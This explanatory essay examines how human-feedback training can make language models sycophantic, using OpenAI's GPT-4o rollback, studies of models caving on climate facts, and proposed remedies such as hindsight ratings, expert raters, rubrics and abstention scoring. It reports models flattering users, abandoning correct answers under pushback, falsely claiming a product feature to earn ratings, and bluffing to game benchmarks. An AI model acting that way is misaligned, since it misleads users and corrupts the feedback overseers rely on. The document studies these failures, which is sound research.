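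OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

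The formula for the optimum shows how that could happen. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave the signals, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores correcting a user's mistake 0.5 higher than endorsing it, and the thumbs ratings score endorsing it 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.3 higher for correction. With β at 0.25, training then reduces the share of endorsing answers from 30% to 11%. If the thumbs ratings have 60% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.1 higher for endorsement, and the share rises from 30% to 39%. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and each signal might look harmless on its own.

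Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and the user trial measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had added to the training. A test based on approval is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned to win approval at the expense of sound advice. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had much the same problem.

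Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company informally calls this kind of testing a "vibe check", the phrase that Karpathy used to dismiss reward models. The testers had noticed a real problem that the measurements missed, but couldn't fully describe it, as is often the case with tacit knowledge. OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements because they were positive and the complaint was vague. It later called releasing the update "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over such complaints even when the measurements look good.

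The episode is good evidence that user feedback can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it published no comparison of versions with and without each change. OpenAI's account also counts in favour of RLHF in one respect, because if the primary reward signal really had been restraining sycophancy, then a reward can teach a model not to flatter users, as the formula implies.

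### How sycophantic models were in 2026

OpenAI's reversal didn't end the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues included OpenAI's later model GPT-5 among the 11 models they compared with people for their study in *Science*. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

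One person asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person's intention commendable. Reddit users preferred the answer that parks have no bins because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. ChatGPT got no facts wrong, but it failed to show common-sense judgement in an everyday situation.

Lee told reporters that making the chatbot's delivery more neutral without changing the content made no difference to how it affected people (WTOP News, *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026). Developers therefore can't solve the problem by training models to sound less gushing. They would have to change which side a model takes, and the study warns that they have a commercial reason not to, since people prefer models that agree with them.

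A report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026 tested whether models stick to facts when a user disagrees. The researchers asked 15 models about climate science and challenged their correct answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with made-up evidence. allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) reports that every model gave way on at least some questions, and that some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*.

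News outlets disagreed about one of the main figures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. allAfrica reports that eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at that point. Only allAfrica's version fits the 35-point fall in accuracy, which would have been far larger if models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers after the first mild objection. Roughly a third of the correct answers changed, most of them after the first objection.

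That is still a poor result, because a user who says only "I don't think that's right" has given the model no new reason to doubt a well-established fact. The models had answered correctly when asked neutrally, so lack of knowledge was mostly not the problem. They failed to push back, much as a model does when it recognises a nonsense question and answers it anyway.

When a model changes its answer in response to made-up evidence, the result is harder to interpret. A model that never reconsidered would also have poor judgement, and a chatbot often can't check what a user tells it. In another of the report's experiments, even the strongest models were 71% to 77% accurate at judging whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Some of the changed answers may therefore reflect a weak grasp of evidence more than a tendency to please users.

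### How much of this comes from human feedback

UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, called the models' readiness to agree a "design flaw" and said they "are incentivised to agree with their user". According to IBTimes UK, the researchers attribute the tendency partly to training that rewards answers users find agreeable and validating. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment can't test it because they examined finished models, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues did, and couldn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of the training.

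Even without feedback, a base model could learn to back down when a user disagrees, because people often back down in the conversations it learns from, out of politeness or because the other person is right. Developers then train models to follow instructions, and a model may treat a user's objection as an instruction to give a different answer. By 2026, language models were also doing much of the rating, so even if a model learned to agree because it was rewarded for it, the reward may not have come directly from a person's choice.

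In the ideal solution, optimisation can only amplify behaviour a model already shows, so training can make the model endorse more mistakes only if it already endorses some. Shapira and colleagues call the earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy mostly observational, because it seldom separates the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

Experiments that compare a model before and after training are more informative. *Machine Bullshit* shows a large change after RLHF in one setting, but it had no control trained on a different reward. Wen and colleagues included such a control and found that a correct reward produced much less of the harmful effect. To test flattery the same way, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on choices that differ only in how much the raters favour agreement, then have users object to correct answers from both.

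## Ways to put more judgement into the feedback

Optimisation amplifies whatever raters reward, so developers who want better judgement from a model can start by improving the ratings. They can change what raters know when rating answers and what raters can record. A rater who approves of a shop owner's plan to pay his supplier in advance might choose differently after seeing the supplier disappear with the money. Another rater might need a lawyer's knowledge, a search engine, or a way to mark which sentence of an answer is wrong.

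### Rating advice after its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing evaluators the consequences of a conversation before asking them to rate it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they used a language model to simulate them. They tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the customer depends on the assistant for product information.

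Suppose the customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying the wrong television is worth −1 to him, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying the right one at the best price would be worth 1. If the assistant falsely claims that one model is 8K and he is 95% convinced, he expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1), or 0.9. An honest answer leads him to buy nothing, which is worth 0. He therefore rates the false claim above the honest answer if he rates the conversation immediately, but below it if he waits until he has unpacked the television, when the false claim turns out to be worth −1.

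The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong about the television 20% of the time, the false claim gets an average rating of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1, or −0.6, which is still worse than honesty. But the simulator must not have access to the assistant's claims, because the assistant could then earn a better rating by making them more persuasive.

The researchers trained small Llama models as assistants and used a larger one as both evaluator and simulator. When they trained a Llama-2 assistant on immediate ratings, simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the average value of their decisions was −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and the average value rose to 0.18. The average value was still 0.12 when the small Llama-2 model simulated the outcomes itself.

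They then had 200 people shop with the help of assistants based on Llama-3, half with each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

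People were about equally happy with the two assistants until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because a language model supplied all the ratings used in training. In a separate check, that model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

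The shop is also an easy case, since the outcome depends only on whether a product has a feature. A simulator with no information about the shop owner's supplier could only guess whether the goods would arrive. Some consequences also take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees only the first N steps after a conversation, the resulting error in comparing two assistants is at most

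γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A simulation might have to run much longer to show the effects of bad advice about a career than of bad advice about a television.

Training on the shop alone with hindsight ratings also slightly improved the assistant's results elsewhere. Its average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

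Real users can give hindsight ratings too. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's advice immediately, and again when the extension detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 71 follow-up ratings. When people changed their trust rating, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. But the statistical evidence for a change was weak (p = 0.045), and a booking doesn't show that someone followed the advice. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings.

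*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a quicker source of hindsight, the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, then complains that the reply ignored this instruction. The researchers give the model the complaint and recalculate the probability of each token in its original reply. If the complaint makes a token less probable, they treat that as a sign that the token contributed to the problem. The method needs no rater, but users also complain about correct answers. A model that gives way to mistaken objections, as many did in UNESCO's tests, could learn from those objections to give the wrong answer before anyone objects.

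### Raters who know the subject

Some mistakes have no obvious consequence, and a rater can catch them only by knowing the subject. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert ratings and fact-checking when people prefer fluent wrong answers. Experts choose differently from other raters, though it is harder to show that their choices are better.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined a public dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. In the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts disagreed on half of all pairs, so hiring experts doesn't by itself give a developer a consistent standard. Jha didn't compare the choices with correct answers, so we can't tell which group was right more often.

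The two groups ranked the six models in the dataset in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to know which model people preferred might see no reason to pay for experts. Jha expects the disagreements to matter more when training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, but didn't train one in the study.

A study of lawyers shows that combining judgements makes feedback more reliable even when the judges are experts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks, and practising lawyers compared them. The document meant to be better won only 66.9% of individual comparisons. When the researchers combined the comparisons for each task, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match.

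Most of the improvement comes from combining many judgements. The lawyers made 51 comparisons per task, or about 17 for each pair of documents. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. By contrast, most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judge each. But asking many experts is expensive. Yang and colleagues value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement.

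Tools can supply some of the missing knowledge more cheaply. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a person or model that doesn't understand a programming language may judge code by its style instead. A rater who can run the program can test whether it works. A rater can also search for "fiduciary intensity" and find no legal use of it, which suggests the term is made up. An empty search is weaker evidence than a failed test, though, because real terms can be obscure.

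There is less evidence that extra time helps on its own, and Wen and colleagues' experiment couldn't isolate its effect.

### Asking raters for their reasons

If an expert prefers the cautious advice about the supplier, her choice alone doesn't show whether she valued the warning or just the careful tone. If she writes that she chose it because the owner couldn't afford to lose the money, it's much less likely that she was only responding to the tone.

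Even pointing to a faulty sentence can convey a lot of information. Suppose an answer has 50 sentences, each equally likely to contain the main error. A rater who reliably identifies the sentence with the error supplies log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits. That is nearly 16 times the 0.36 bits estimated for one of InstructGPT's comparisons.

Developers have often collected such details without training on them. Anthropic's early raters could mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 project on long research reports, 16 raters justified their choices in writing, but the researchers used the justifications only to check quality.

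Other researchers do train on written feedback. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes one method that trains a model to respond to the words of the feedback without turning them into a number. Another rewrites the feedback as a series of comments made in hindsight, which the model uses to correct itself. The model's existing knowledge helps it connect a comment such as "this confuses revenue with profit" to similar mistakes elsewhere.

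Written reasons are limited to what raters can put into words. A rater who senses that "fiduciary intensity" means nothing may write only "unclear", which would also describe a sensible but badly written answer. The reasons may also be invented. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding real opinions, or formed preferences on the spot from cues in the question. Such raters would still give a reason if asked, but it might not be reliable.

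A model can also write a critique to help the rater. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to point out errors in code. People working with it caught more errors than people working alone. CriticGPT also reported errors that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

Checking a specific objection is usually easier than searching a long answer for mistakes. A rater with no legal training could at least look into a note saying that company lawyers don't measure "fiduciary intensity". But a critic built from the same base model as the chatbot may also fail to flag the phrase. If developers train the critic on raters' approval, it could also learn to make objections that merely sound convincing. One persuasive false objection could then mislead many raters in the same direction.

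### Written principles and rubrics

Raters also apply different standards, which can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two RLHF datasets and removed the most inconsistent raters. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

One remedy is to write down the standard and have a language model apply it. In 2022, Anthropic had a model choose the less harmful of two answers by picking the one a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* that these virtues can conflict, and that the less harmful answer may still be harmful. They also cite an estimate that a model's ratings cost about a tenth as much as people's, which helps explain why developers use them anyway.

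A rubric is more specific. For the shop owner's question, it might give one point for asking whether he could survive losing the money and another for not assuming the supplier is honest. A model checks each criterion, and the total becomes the reward.

Models apply standards more consistently than people in some tests. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on the better answer nearly 80% of the time over 300 samples, while different language models agreed more than 90% of the time. But a written standard doesn't guarantee consistent decisions. Jha found that three models reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. When only the format of the verdict changed, one model gave the same verdict on just 47.2% of pairs. Developers can check for the effect of order by presenting each pair both ways.

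Research on rubrics as rewards has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues summarise a 2025 study which reported that models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with a preference-based reward model. Another, from 2026, found that rubrics also worked better in medicine and science than asking a model for a single overall score. Yet in Yang and colleagues' own experiment, rubrics did far worse than comparisons. The lawyers' rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.150 with the intended order of quality, and scoring took more than twice as long as comparing. Model graders showed the same pattern.

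The kind of task may explain much of the difference. An instruction to write three paragraphs and mention a deadline is easy to split into criteria, but the quality of a legal argument isn't. The lawyers' experiment also measured how well graders recognised quality and didn't train a model on their scores. It judged the graders against the quality the researchers had asked Claude to produce, so the rubrics would do badly if the three versions differed mainly in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

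The project on research reports combines the two methods. Its raters read two reports in full and chose the better one overall, and the researchers used these choices to train a model to write a rubric for each question. This approach starts from an overall human judgement and gives developers criteria they can inspect, but it still loses any part of the judgement that the rubric can't express.

### Whose judgement a model grader applies

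The person who writes a rubric chooses the criteria, but a grading model applies them to each answer, using what it learned from other people's writing and from earlier feedback. A criterion that rewards challenging false premises won't help if the grading model treats "fiduciary intensity" as a real legal term.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Raters can extend the developers' judgement to more cases, provide evidence about something the developers don't know, or have the authority to decide how the model should behave. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, which fits the first role. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, which fits the second.

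Writing a rubric lets the developer choose the standard again, but the grader may still apply it much as a crowdworker would. All three of Jha's model graders agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but couldn't check this. If that explains the gap, replacing hired raters with a model still passes on some of the same judgement.

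### Scoring that makes guessing costly

A model can learn to bluff even from a test with a perfect answer key. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, proves a lower limit on a base model's error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can't recover a date the model never learned, but it can teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

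Most tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on the rest, but if it guesses, it scores 68 on average and makes 32 false statements. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will therefore pick one that guesses over one that admits ignorance.

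The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should respond "I don't know." At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

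| Chance of being right | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the example with 100 questions, a threshold of 0.75 leaves the honest model at 60 points but lowers the bluffer's score to −28. Stating the threshold also lets one model suit different purposes. Someone naming a boat may want the model's best guess, while someone asking about a dose of medicine may want an answer only if the model's confidence is very high.

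The rule depends on models having usable information about their own confidence. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt this, arguing that language models can't examine their own certainty and that phrases such as "I'm not sure" only reflect what is likely in the text. Kadavath and colleagues' results count against the strong form of this view. So does *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which found that GPT-4o was more likely to decline a question when the probabilities it gave to its answers showed less confidence. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or the other factors tested. The critics' argument about wording is stronger, since a model's phrases may not match these probabilities.

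Training models to respond to the threshold has been harder than deriving the rule. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most methods that reward abstaining build in a single attitude to risk. One earlier attempt to vary the threshold failed to make models adjust their behaviour to it. The paper proposes a new way to teach them this.

Measuring confidence is also difficult. *CalibraRL* (2026) separates correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and estimates confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This takes little compute, but the average can stay high even when the model guesses a key fact. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 but the crucial date only 0.2, the average is still 0.95.

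Penalties work less well when a model believes its wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers aren't always random guesses and that a model can be confident in a false one. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a model that is 90% sure of a popular myth should answer, and it will repeat the myth. The penalty can correct this during training only if the answer key has the correct answer.

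Kalai and colleagues also deliberately limited their analysis to plausible answers that are either right or wrong. Their rule doesn't reward "this question makes no sense" over "I don't know", and it doesn't cover hidden context, such as when someone asks about phones but means landlines. A developer could extend the rule by giving 1 point for correctly rejecting a nonsense question and deducting 3 for rejecting a sensible one. Rejecting a question would then have a positive expected score when the model is more than 75% sure that it is nonsense. To teach the difference, the training set would need many questions of both kinds, and someone would have to label them correctly.

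### More varied raters

Many questions about values or everyday life have no answer key, and for these some critics recommend a wider range of raters. The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt make this case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*. They argue that knowledge is spread across a community, that people in different social positions notice different things, and that comparing their views exposes assumptions nobody in a uniform group would question. Their example is primatology, where researchers paid too little attention to the role of females in animal hierarchies until more women entered the field.

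Drawing raters from different groups can correct errors that are common in only one group. If 60% of one group believe a falsehood but only 10% of another do, 35% of an equal mix believe it, so the majority is right. Variety doesn't help when nearly every group makes the same mistake, such as taking "fiduciary intensity" for a real legal term.

The main objection is that a varied group of raters may know no more about the user's situation than a uniform one. In the painkiller example, no rater knows whether the patient is an adult or a child. Recruiting more parents might increase the share who imagine a child, but that would only change which assumption prevails in the feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related objection that developers should find out whether ratings express real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

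The objection holds for facts that only the user knows, but people with different experience may be better at noticing that a fact is missing. Parents and nurses may be more likely than other raters to notice that nobody has said who is ill. Only a minority of raters has to notice this for the clarifying question to be preferred. Developers would gain more from recruiting raters with such experience than from seeking variety for its own sake, and they would have to make sure that averaging the ratings doesn't hide what those raters notice.

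### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these remedies the leading companies use, or how well they work. OpenAI didn't say how it weighted the reward signals behind the GPT-4o update. Anthropic has published a principle against going along with a false premise, but readers can't tell from it how much of a model's pushback came from human comparisons and how much from AI feedback based on the principle.

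According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He also notes that without the instructions given to raters, outsiders can't check whether a finished model behaves in the ways its developers asked raters to favor.
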